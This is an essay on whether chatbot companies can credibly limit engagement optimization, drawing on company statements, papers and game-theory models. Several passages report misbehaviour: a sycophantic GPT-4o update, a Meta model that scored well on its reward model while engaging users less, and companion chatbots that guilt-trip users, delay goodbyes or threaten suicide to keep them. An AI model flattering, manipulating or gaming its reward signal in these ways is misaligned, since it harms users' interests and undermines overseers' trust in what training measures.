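# Can chatbot firms credibly commit to limits on engagement optimization?

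## Engagement optimization and the problem of a believable promise

Engagement optimization means choosing a product's training, features or metrics so that people use it longer or return more often. Social media companies have done this for years, and AI chatbot firms can do it too. An engagement limit is any rule under which a chatbot firm gives up some of this optimization. Several firms have announced such limits. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states that the company does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. Anthropic has said that its chatbot Claude will stay free of advertising, according to AiNews.

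It is unclear whether to believe these announcements, because the firms that make them compete for the same users. In December 2025, weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by AP. A firm under that pressure has reasons to drop a limit that loses it users, and to keep quiet about doing so. Proposals for holding firms to such limits range from a firm's own binding rules, through industry bodies and app stores, to statutes. Some critics think engagement is the wrong thing to limit.

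### How firms tune a chatbot for engagement

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with simulated friends and fictional characters, published an early and simple method for optimizing engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) counted a chatbot's reply as engaging if the user sent another message. The researchers trained a small model to predict that outcome, had the chatbot draft several replies at each turn, and showed the user the draft that scored highest. The score included no other judgement about what makes a conversation good. They tested the method with A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare their behaviour. Conversations grew by up to 70%, and the share of users who came back rose by more than 30%. The underlying chatbot was weak by today's standards,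 so the percentages are a poor guide to what a modern system would gain, but the method remains relevant.

Firms can choose from several engagement metrics. Chai's first was mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends per session. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), also from Chai, used the average time spent per visiting user. Daily active users, the number of different people who use a product on a given day, counts newcomers and regulars together. Return rate, the share of users who come back within a day, week or month, is closest to what a business wants, but it is slow to measure. Irvine and colleagues pointed out that a thirty-day figure takes thirty days to collect, with the same users on the same chatbot throughout. Firms therefore look for quick signals that predict return, and train on those.

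*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) documents a full cycle of this kind at Meta, for the models behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to raise engagement breadth, the share of periods in a test week in which the average user was active, and engagement depth, the average total activity of users who were active at all. Neither can serve directly as a training target, because no formula links the text of a reply to a user's later visits. The engineers therefore trained reward models to score candidate replies, mainly using annotators' rankings of how engaging replies were. Two other models, trained on the behaviour of real users, helped select training examples. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and the other predicted whether the user would give a thumbs-up.

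Each new version then typically went to a random tenth of traffic for seven days, while another tenth kept the old one. Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement, and the best gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. With the other version, depth among real users fell by 2.9%, even though the reward model had rated its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, an unusually high share. The engineers had trained the chatbot to score well on the reward model rather than to engage people, and only the live test could confirm this.

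Meta has used a similar method on its general chatbot, but with a signal that doesn't measure time. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta AI on the heart emoji, which users attach to about one reply in a thousand. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with users coming back. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. They compared three versions of the model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. The middle version drew 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the most aggressive one drew 28% more, while scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When optimized too heavily for hearts, the model began ending its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" The test measured hearts and not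 returning users, so it doesn't show whether the training itself brought people back. But a firm that had promised not to use time spent as a metric could follow this procedure without breaking its promise.

OpenAI combines the same elements differently. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT on weighted reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. It then tests a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The weights matter a good deal. An added signal from user ratings probably helped make an April 2025 update of GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter and agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A Wall Street Journal article, excerpted by ziyunli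 in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o largely on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

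Firms can also increase engagement through product features, which need no training run. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology, lists common ones: replies that end in a follow-up question or a teaser, rewards for logging in every day, long-term memory of the user, and exits that are awkward to use. Many companion apps also send notifications to message users first. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reports from an analysis of popular apps that some replies delay a goodbye by making users feel guilty or hinting that they will miss something. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) used diaries and interviews to follow 16 young adults in romantic relationships with chatbots. It found that some chatbots coaxed users to keep talking, said they needed the users' care, and escalated the relationship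 unasked. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The sample is too small to show how common such behavior is.

A design feature also does not prove the developer's motive. JCOTS notes that such designs can do harm even when the developer doesn't intend it, and that a follow-up question may help a user learn what to ask.

### Assistants, companions and who pays

Assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose chatbots that people use mainly for tasks. Companions, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, are chatbots built around a lasting persona and relationship. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) lists their usual features as professions of affection, a memory for personal details, a consistent personality and, often, unprompted messages. A short visit to an assistant can mean that the user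 got what she came for, but *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes the depth and duration of the relationship as the commercial metric for companions.

In practice, the uses of assistants and companion apps overlap. Fraser and colleagues describe people who start with a practical purpose and only later embrace the relationship. JCOTS cites a British survey in which teenagers' preferred "companion" was ChatGPT, and a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that only 5% of people who turn to AI for emotional support use a product sold for companionship. OpenAI data reported by Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, show work falling from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests to ChatGPT, while advice overtook writing. These figures don't measure companionship, since non-work requests also include tasks such as planning a holiday. But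 the overlap means that a limit written only for companion apps would miss much of the conduct it targets, and an assistant with such limits may lose users to companion apps as well as to other assistants.

How a firm earns its money changes what it wants from its users. A subscriber pays a flat fee, such as $8 a month for ChatGPT's cheapest paid tier at its American launch or $9.99 for Character.AI's. An extra hour of chat brings in no more revenue and adds to the firm's computing costs. The firm needs her to renew, so it cares more about return rate than about hours. Advertising ties income to use far more tightly. OpenAI lets advertisers in ChatGPT pay by the view or by the click, and each additional conversation gives it another place to put an ad.

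OpenAI has both kinds of income, and its ad income is growing fast. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the ad business reached an annualized $1 billion within 200 days of launch and that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. By early December the rate was $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to OpenAI's finance chief in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That figure followed the Cyber Monday shopping peak and may not last. The spread of the business is harder to attribute to the season. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that it covers 83 countries and has more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August.

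Companion apps have an even stronger incentive to maximize engagement. Rijo cites an estimate from the ad-quality firm Deepsee.io that fewer than 5% of their users subscribe, and a small industry now sells advertising inside chatbot conversations. Subscriptions don't guarantee restraint either, because users who have grown attached to a persona also renew.

### Five kinds of limit

A firm can hold back at five different points, and outsiders have a much better view of some than of others.

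| What the firm limits | Chatbot example | Can outsiders observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| A metric | OpenAI says it does not optimize ChatGPT for time spent | No. The evidence lies in internal test reports and staff targets |
| A training signal | OpenAI says it changed how it uses feedback from users | No. Outsiders can only look for traces in the model's behaviour |
| A feature | A companion app lets users leave at the first goodbye, with no pleading or teasers | Yes, by using the app |
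| Time of use | ChatGPT suggests a break during long sessions | Yes, though not how often other users see the reminder |
| A revenue source | Anthropic keeps advertising out of Claude | Yes. An ad has to be visible to work |

The two limits that outsiders cannot observe also affect the product most, since metrics and training signals shape every reply. They are also easy to word vaguely. OpenAI's remark about feedback does not specify what changed, so nobody could say what would break it. The company set out its advertising principles in January 2026. According to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026), the pledge on time spent looked harder to keep than the promises about how ads would appear and what data they would use.

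A limit on one part of a chatbot also leaves the other parts unrestricted. A chatbot can remind users to take breaks even if its conversational style was trained on whether users keep chatting. Even a visible feature may reach only some users. During one of Meta's tests, an outsider with a single account had about a 90% chance of never seeing the new version.

### What makes a promise credible

A credible commitment is a promise that others can expect the promiser to keep, because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. Sincerity isn't enough, because the managers who made the promise may leave, or may face a bad quarter and a rival's new release. For a breach to hurt the firm, somebody must notice it and be able to respond. Users can leave, a rival can retaliate, or a court can impose a fine.

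Two recent mathematical models of competition between AI providers show why believable promises matter. In one version of the model in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), each provider commits to a rule for how its chatbot converses, and the user compares the rules and picks the one that promises her most. Competition then gives her nearly as much as a chatbot perfectly aligned with her interests would. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), providers also commit before users choose, and in its personalized variant each user sees only the rules that govern her own conversations. Both models assume that providers can commit. Without that assumption the favorable result no longer follows, because a user cannot reward the more restrained chatbot if the restraint may end with the next update or if she cannot see it.

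Competition between firms adds a second difficulty. In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if all held back, but each gains by not holding back. Fishing fleets that deplete a shared sea are the textbook case. A chatbot firm in that position might truly prefer that all firms limit engagement optimization and still not limit its own.

### A game between two firms

In a simple example, two firms, A and B, have similar chatbots. In each period, each firm either restrains itself by keeping an engagement limit or optimizes for engagement. The table gives their profits in illustrative units, with A's first.

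| | B restrains | B optimizes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **A optimizes** | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

If B restrains, A earns 12 by optimizing and 10 by restraining. If B optimizes, A earns 7 by optimizing and 5 by restraining. A therefore earns 2 more by optimizing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In a single round, both firms optimize and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had restrained. Exchanging promises beforehand doesn't change these payoffs. Firms can end up poorer when both optimize because the users they lure from each other cancel out, while they still pay for lawsuits and the computing power used in longer conversations, and lose some subscribers' trust.

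Firms meet more than once, however, and the future can discipline the present. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. It is close to 1 for a patient firm and lower for one that is short of cash or doubts that it will survive. Suppose each firm restrains until it discovers that the other has optimized, and from then on optimizes for good. The threat is believable, since optimizing is the best reply to a rival that optimizes. Suppose also that a breach stays hidden for k periods. Restraint for ever is worth

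10 / (1 − d).

A breach earns 12 in each of the first k periods and 7 in every period after that, which is worth

[12(1 − d^k) + 7d^k] / (1 − d).

Restraint is at least as good when 10 ≥ 12 − 5d^k, or

d^k ≥ (12 − 10) / (12 − 7) = 0.4.

With d = 0.9, the left side is about 0.43 after eight periods and 0.39 after nine, so discovery must come within eight. If a period is a quarter of a year, that is two years. The limit is four periods for a less patient pair of firms with d = 0.8, and seventeen for a more patient pair with d = 0.95. These limits assume that the firms retaliate forever, which makes the agreement easier to sustain because the punishment is as heavy as it can be. If the firms instead return to restraint after eight periods of retaliation, discovery must come within five periods when d = 0.9.

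Anthropic's promise about advertising would easily pass such a test, since a rival would see the first ad within days. A promise about a training signal might fail it at any realistic level of patience. The gain from a breach also comes early, as Meta's engineers could measure theirs after one week.

An outside penalty can deter even firms with no patience. Let p be the probability that a regulator, a court or an industry body catches a firm that optimizes in a given period, and F the fine. Optimizing brings a firm 2 more whatever its rival does, so restraint is more profitable when p × F exceeds 2. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, the fine must be above 8, four times the gain. This calculation covers a single period, and a single fine for a ten-period breach must outweigh ten periods of gains. Weaker penalties can also help. If the expected fine is only 1, and both firms still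 face it after their agreement collapses, the condition for repeated play loosens to d^k ≥ 0.2. At d = 0.9, the agreement then holds even if a breach can stay hidden for fifteen periods, rather than eight.

If each firm earns 11 instead of 7 when both optimize, optimizing is still the better choice in a single round. But the firms no longer face a collective action problem, because each now earns more than the 10 it would get from mutual restraint. Only users now have an interest in restraint, and they are not players in this game. In repeated play the condition becomes d^k ≥ (12 − 10) / (12 − 11) = 2, which no discount factor below 1 can meet. No agreement between the firms will therefore last without outside force, however quickly they detect a breach.

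That force must also be stronger. A firm that restrains itself while its rival does not now gives up 6 (11 minus 5), so the expected fine must exceed 6 for restraint to be the better choice whatever the rival does. If the chance of being caught is one in four, the fine itself must exceed 24. An expected fine between 2 and 6 could sustain restraint once both firms practised it, but neither would want to be the first to adopt it.

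Chatbot firms are playing a game whose payoffs depend largely on where the extra engagement comes from. If longer sessions with one chatbot mostly replace sessions with another, the gains cancel and the payoff for mutual optimizing is nearer 7. If they replace sleep, television or an evening with friends, both firms can grow at once, and advertising turns that growth into income, which moves the payoff towards 11. Flat subscriptions, lawsuits and users who quit in disgust lower it again. The best available evidence on which number is closer is what firms lost when they tried restraint and how social media companies behaved when they faced a similar choice.

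## The view that a firm can bind itself

Firms that promise restraint usually argue that it is profitable. Subscribers renew when a chatbot helps them, so a firm that depends on subscriptions should want to help them without prolonging the conversation. OpenAI made this argument in August 2025, writing that someone whom ChatGPT helps will "decide to subscribe for the long haul." Anthropic relies on it too. *Claude is a space to think*, the February 2026 post that pledged to keep Claude free of ads, names enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions as the company's sources of revenue.

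The firms also treat trust as an asset. People tell a chatbot things they would not type into a search engine. Anthropic analyzed conversations with Claude and found that an appreciable portion were sensitive or deeply personal. Users who suspected the chatbot of manipulating them would share less or leave. When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it wrote of the need to "keep the trust that makes ChatGPT valuable."

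Publicity makes a promise harder to break. Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced its pledge alongside a Super Bowl commercial aimed at rivals that put ads in their chatbots. A sponsored link in Claude would now be a news story, and OpenAI could use the commercial against Anthropic. A firm that had never mentioned the subject could introduce ads with much less embarrassment.

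The subscription argument is weakest for people who will never pay, and OpenAI now funds their use partly with ads. The strength of the other two arguments depends on exactly what the firms promised.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI published its statement on 4 August 2025, a few months after it had withdrawn the sycophantic GPT-4o update. In the central sentence, OpenAI writes, "Instead of measuring success by time spent or clicks, we care more about" whether the user leaves having done what she came for. It is unclear whether OpenAI has dropped time spent and clicks as measures, as "instead of" suggests, or only ranks them lower, as "care more" suggests.

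OpenAI says it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Nobody outside the company could score the one test it set itself, which was whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support.

OpenAI rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success but openly kept whether users return. A user who chats for ten minutes every morning and every night, and feels uneasy when she can't, counts as a success by that measure. In a February 2026 post, Anthropic instead grouped how often people return with time spent, as two things that advertising would tempt a firm to optimize and that may diverge from being helpful.

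In January 2026, OpenAI said in its advertising principles, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." This is firmer than the August wording because it contains no comparison, but narrower because it no longer mentions clicks. OpenAI began selling ads by the click shortly afterward. The statement is also in the present tense, so OpenAI could end the practice the next month without having made a false statement in January.

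### Anthropic's pledge on advertising

Anthropic said that "Claude will remain ad-free." It specified that users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, advertisers will not influence Claude's answers, and the answers will contain no product placements that users did not ask for.

Anthropic conceded that some kinds of advertising, such as ads that users choose to see, might avoid some of the problems, but it rejected them anyway. It argued from the history of ad-supported products that advertising incentives tend to grow once they enter revenue targets and product development, and that clear boundaries become blurred. This is a good argument for promising no ads at all. The first ad would publicly break that promise, while a promise of tasteful ads can be weakened one format at a time without any single step looking like a breach.

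The pledge has gaps, however. Anthropic explained why ads would give it a reason to increase how long users spend with Claude and how often they return, but it did not promise to keep either measure out of training or testing, and subscriptions still give it a reason to care whether users return. It also plans to let Claude handle purchases and bookings that users initiate, and it did not rule out taking a fee from the seller. Finally, the pledge allows Anthropic to change course and commits it only to explaining why: "Should we need to revisit this approach, we'll be transparent about our reasons."

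The pledge was still in place on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed to list its shares on Nasdaq. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no ad tier or sponsored answers in the filing, and no sign that the company intends to sell ads. Revenue in the first half of 2026 came from subscriptions and metered use of the models, and was fourteen times that of a year earlier.

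Keeping ads out has cost Anthropic little so far, and the company has not yet had to keep that pledge in a year when the money would have mattered. An ad business the size of ChatGPT's, which EconoTimes reported at $3 billion a year, would have added about 6% to Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. Anthropic also held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in the middle of the year.

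### Behaviour documents and public-benefit status

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that set out how their models should behave. Claude's constitution describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, guides the model's training, and includes genuine helpfulness among its core principles. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. Critics can cite these documents as a standard when a chatbot flatters users or discourages them from leaving.

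A company's written standard for its model covers the model's replies but doesn't limit the company's targets. A product team can take several models that all meet the standard and release the one with the highest user return rate. A bad reply doesn't prove that the company broke its promise, since training often fails to produce what the developer wanted. The company can also rewrite the standard. OpenAI had already identified sycophancy as something ChatGPT should avoid when it released the April 2025 update, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

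Public-benefit status, at least, has legal force. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Directors with that duty can turn down advertising money and defend the decision to stockholders.

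Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit with a public benefit. That duty doesn't require them to turn down advertising revenue. OpenAI justified advertising by its mission to benefit all of humanity, arguing that ads pay for wider access. Anthropic also called wider access central to its mission, but cited that mission as a reason to expand without selling users' attention. Either company's board could defend either choice as balanced.

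Few people could enforce the duty in court. Delaware law reserves such suits for stockholders, who rarely sue to make a company earn less. In a listed company, those who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A user who thinks a chatbot manipulated her cannot sue to enforce the duty. She may be able to sue over a deceptive statement, but that claim does not depend on the company's charter.

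Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closer to an outside enforcer. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, so they could replace directors who abandoned the pledge if they thought the pledge important enough. But their stated task is to help ensure that Anthropic balances its goals responsibly, which is much broader than keeping ads out of Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if employees support them.

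The seven co-founders will also control 50.1% of the vote on most matters that go to stockholders. This protects the pledge from new investors who might want advertising revenue, but not from the founders themselves.

### OpenAI's wording under pressure

OpenAI's August 2025 statement met its first test within about two months. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack who described it to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set goals, including raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI later missed its larger target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's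 ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, reported that it was only nearing that number in late July 2026.

The goal was consistent with the August wording, because OpenAI had disclaimed time spent and clicks, and daily active users can rise without anyone staying longer. But it conflicted with the spirit of the statement. In August the company had presented return as evidence that ChatGPT was useful, whereas in October it made more daily use the target, with a deadline, and the stated problem was that a safer chatbot appealed less. A team can meet such a target by making ChatGPT more helpful or by making it harder to stay away from, and daily active users would rise either way. In mid-October Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that ChatGPT could be more of a friend again.

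The metric's history makes the August statement look less like a sacrifice. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month, which was controversial inside the company. By April 2025, the daily and weekly return rate was an important measure. OpenAI exempted that rate, which its product team already relied on, when it said what it would not measure success by. It still treats frequent use as good news. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), published in June, reports that the longer people have used ChatGPT, the more frequently they turn to it and the more kinds of task they give it.

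The "code red" of December 2025 is weaker evidence against the company. None of its aims contradicts the promise about time spent, and a faster chatbot may shorten visits. Personalization is more ambiguous, because a chatbot that knows a user well is more useful to her but also harder to leave for a rival.

OpenAI's move into advertising was harder to reconcile with its earlier statements. In a 2024 talk at Harvard, Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as a "last resort" business model, according to Tubefilter (2026). His concern was that ads make the company's interests diverge from the user's. He was giving opinions and promised nothing, so the launch of ads broke no commitment. But anyone who had relied on the "last resort" remark as a forecast would have been wrong within two years. In the January 2026 announcement, OpenAI described its enterprise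 and subscription businesses as "already strong" and said it wanted a diverse revenue model, so the launch did not look like a last resort.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ads began on 9 February for logged-in American adults on the free and cheapest paid tiers. In March the company announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by 11 August ads had launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. People on the free tier can opt out of ads if they accept fewer free messages a day.

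OpenAI gave its promise about time spent less prominence as its ad business grew. In January the promise appeared under the heading "Long-term value." The February post uses the same heading for text about how ads help people discover products. OpenAI closed that post with a list of what "will always remain true": independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control for users. Time spent is not on the list, and OpenAI did not mention it in its 31 August post on the growth of the ad business. The omission isn't a reversal, because both posts refer back to the advertising principles and OpenAI withdrew none of them, but it does suggest which principles the company most wants people to remember.

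By the end of August most advertisers' campaigns were bidding for clicks or for outcomes such as sales. This too is in tension with OpenAI's August 2025 statement that it didn't measure success by clicks, but it doesn't contradict it, because OpenAI was writing about use of the product before it had ads. Payment by click or sale is also easier to reconcile with the promise about time than payment by view, because a two-minute conversation that ends in a purchase earns as much as a two-hour one.

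The launch is also a rare test of the argument that the need to keep users' trust restrains a firm. In March OpenAI reported no impact on its measures of consumer trust and low rates of people dismissing ads, and in August it wrote that these measures remained strong, but it published no figures. If the reports are right, the company introduced something its chief executive had found unsettling and lost no trust that it could detect. Perhaps users were satisfied because the ads were labelled and separate, as promised. Or perhaps they don't react much to changes of this kind, in which case breaking a promise about a training signal, which they can't see, would do OpenAI very little harm.

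OpenAI came closest to contradicting itself in December 2026. In January it had written, "We prioritize user trust and user experience over revenue." On 3 December its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a memo to staff that "time-discounted revenue" would be the company's north star, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). He wrote that staff should weigh a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it, and should not chase "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, which need a further step to turn into revenue. He also wrote that they should plan around six months rather than two years.

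Brockman's ranking of revenue above user numbers can just about be reconciled with what OpenAI had written on 31 August, that protecting users' trust "remains our North Star." None of the reported passages ranks revenue above trust, and a company could pursue revenue within limits that protect users' trust. But the two statements are still in tension, because a company can't have two overriding priorities.

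OpenAI's promise about time spent still holds after this memo, which demotes a usage metric, but the pressure to break it has grown. Annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% short of target, and the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. Its six-month horizon also makes it resemble the impatient firm in the two-firm game, which keeps to a limit only if a breach would be discovered quickly. OpenAI has nonetheless kept to the promise's narrow wording, and none of these events shows it training or selecting models for time spent.

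### Character.AI and users under 18

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that by 25 November it would remove its core feature, open-ended chat with characters, for users under 18. Until then it would limit how long they could chat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists the restriction in its guide to the app, along with a separate version for teenagers with restricted chat features and a two-hour daily limit.

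Character.AI banned teenagers from its chatbots without any rival agreeing to do the same, but it was under outside pressure. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that several suits accused the company of endangering children and that lawmakers were also pressing it. In the terms of the two-firm game, the expected penalty for serving teenagers had risen sharply. A teenager who chats for hours on a free account brings in modest revenue, and after the lawsuits she also posed a large legal risk. Character.AI may have concluded that she was no longer worth having as a customer. That is a sensible reason to hold back, but it makes the ban evidence for the power of courts at least as much as for a firm's power to bind itself.

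There seems to be no public figure for how much use the company lost. Comparing user numbers before and after would be misleading, because the later count would still include teenagers who pass for adults and would exclude adults who left rather than take an age check. The promise's value also depends on how many teenagers get past the check. Child safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages.

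Rivals followed only in part, and OpenAI still let teenagers use its chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in November 2025 that parents could get alerts if their children indicated that they planned to harm themselves, and that the company planned age verification and a more restrictive model for teenagers. Meta went further and announced in January 2026 that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had built a new version, though a pause is easier to undo than a ban. Teenagers who lost their Character.AI chats could turn to ChatGPT, which was already the most popular "companion" in the British survey of teenagers. One firm's restraint can therefore leave total use almost unchanged.

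### What makes a self-imposed limit stronger

A firm that gives up revenue tied to engagement has less incentive to maximize it. Anthropic's staff have no advertising target that longer conversations would help them meet. OpenAI has kept that incentive and promised not to act on it, so its managers must resist it every quarter. Giving up revenue is more convincing when the firm needs the money, so Anthropic's pledge to forgo advertising would be more credible if the company kept it through a year of falling revenue.

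More precise wording would also help. OpenAI could promise not to use session length, messages per session or return rate to train models, choose which version to release or set staff goals. It could also promise ninety days' notice of any change. These terms would still have allowed the Code Orange goal, because daily active users can grow through newcomers alone. To rule that goal out, the commitment would have to name daily active users. OpenAI might reasonably refuse, since every business counts its customers, but the public would at least learn where the limit ends.

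When a firm tries to bind itself, the hardest part is finding someone else who can hold it to its word. It could write the limit into its subscription contract, so that customers could claim refunds after a breach. It could amend its charter so that dropping the limit required the consent of an independent body such as Anthropic's Trust. Or it could give a named auditor access to its test reports and the right to publish their contents. OpenAI's two statements and Anthropic's pledge name no one with any such power. Character.AI didn't need to name anyone, because the families suing it were already in court, and a return to open-ended chat for children would have given their lawyers new evidence.

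## The view that the industry can police itself

OpenAI and Anthropic name no outside judge in their promises. A self-regulatory body, which an industry funds to set rules for its members and judge whether they comply, could fill that role. It could also reduce the number of users each firm loses by showing restraint. The speaker who opened a discussion of companion chatbots at Brookings (2026) said that a company finds it hard to improve its designs alone because it loses market share. If every large firm lets users leave at the first goodbye, none of them loses users to a rival whose chatbot presses them to stay.

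BBB National Programs, an American nonprofit that runs self-regulation programs for advertising and privacy, makes other arguments in *AI Chatbot Companions*. Engle, the nonprofit's head of policy, writes that AI companies could agree on standards and submit to outside accountability without waiting for a "slow-moving and patchwork" legislative process. She also considers individual firms' safeguards too easy to escape, since a teenager can evade parental controls or switch apps. Her colleague Protzmann adds that as state laws diverge, national firms may come under pressure to adopt one uniform standard.

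A private code also avoids First Amendment challenges, because the amendment binds only the government. In *AI Companion Tech Governance*, slides for a May 2026 conference, Engle, Atleson and Evans (2026) doubted that legislation on chatbots would survive such a challenge, given how courts had treated laws on social media. Video games offer a precedent. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent games to minors, and cited the industry's voluntary rating system as one reason the state didn't need the law.

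### The AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative

BBB National Programs already runs the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), which polices advertising to children. By October 2025, CARU had spent 15 months in a working group with toy, gaming, food, streaming and advertising-technology brands, developing a guide to the risks that generative AI poses to children (BBB National Programs, 2025). BBB National Programs then moved the group to its research foundation, the Center for Industry Self-Regulation, and made chatbots and companions an immediate priority. The AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative grew out of this move.

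The center has invited chatbot developers and platforms, along with consumer brands, game makers and streaming services that use chatbots. It also wants child psychologists, AI safety experts, and groups that represent industry, consumers, children and teenagers. Engle and colleagues outlined two phases. In the first, participants would agree on safeguards for chatbots that children and teenagers use, drawing on a list of harms, general safety principles, tests of how common each harm is, and standards for chatbot behavior. In the second, the center would publish the safeguards, ask firms to adopt them, and set up a third party to hold those firms to account.

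Both phases of the Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative* were still marked "Proposed" in May 2026. On the initiative's page, the center describes a group that includes AI companies and major brands, but it names none of them and asks interested organizations to arrange a phone call. No major chatbot firm appears to have announced joining, and the center appears to have published no draft safeguards.

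The outline of the two phases doesn't mention engagement, but the center's list of risks includes "compulsive use", and Engle's essay counts manipulative engagement tactics among the dangers to children. Protzmann, who leads the project, has written in some detail about state laws against such tactics. The safeguards could therefore easily be extended to features such as messages that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. A rule about metrics or training signals would be a much bigger step, and the code would not cover adults either way.

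The claim about speed has not held up so far. When Engle wrote her essay in late 2025, six states had passed laws regulating AI chatbots. By May 2026, she and her fellow speakers counted at least nine state laws on chatbots and mental health. They noted that the newer ones, in Washington, Oregon and Idaho, require firms to avoid manipulative engagement techniques. Over the same period, the initiative moved from an invitation to a proposal.

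### What the firms have organized themselves

Chatbot firms have also discussed companions outside BBB National Programs. On 17 November 2025, Stanford University and Anthropic held a workshop with participants from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Character.AI, universities and advocacy groups. The resulting white paper, *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), recommends that industry build safeguards and resist incentives to maximize engagement, but the companies whose staff attended did not commit to doing so. Participants also disagreed about how much emotional intimacy a companion should foster and when protecting adults becomes paternalism. A code for children avoids much of that dispute, which may be why BBB National Programs started with one.

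Three of the largest firms are planning a self-regulatory organization, but none of its reported tasks concerns engagement. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The firms hope to launch it by early 2027.

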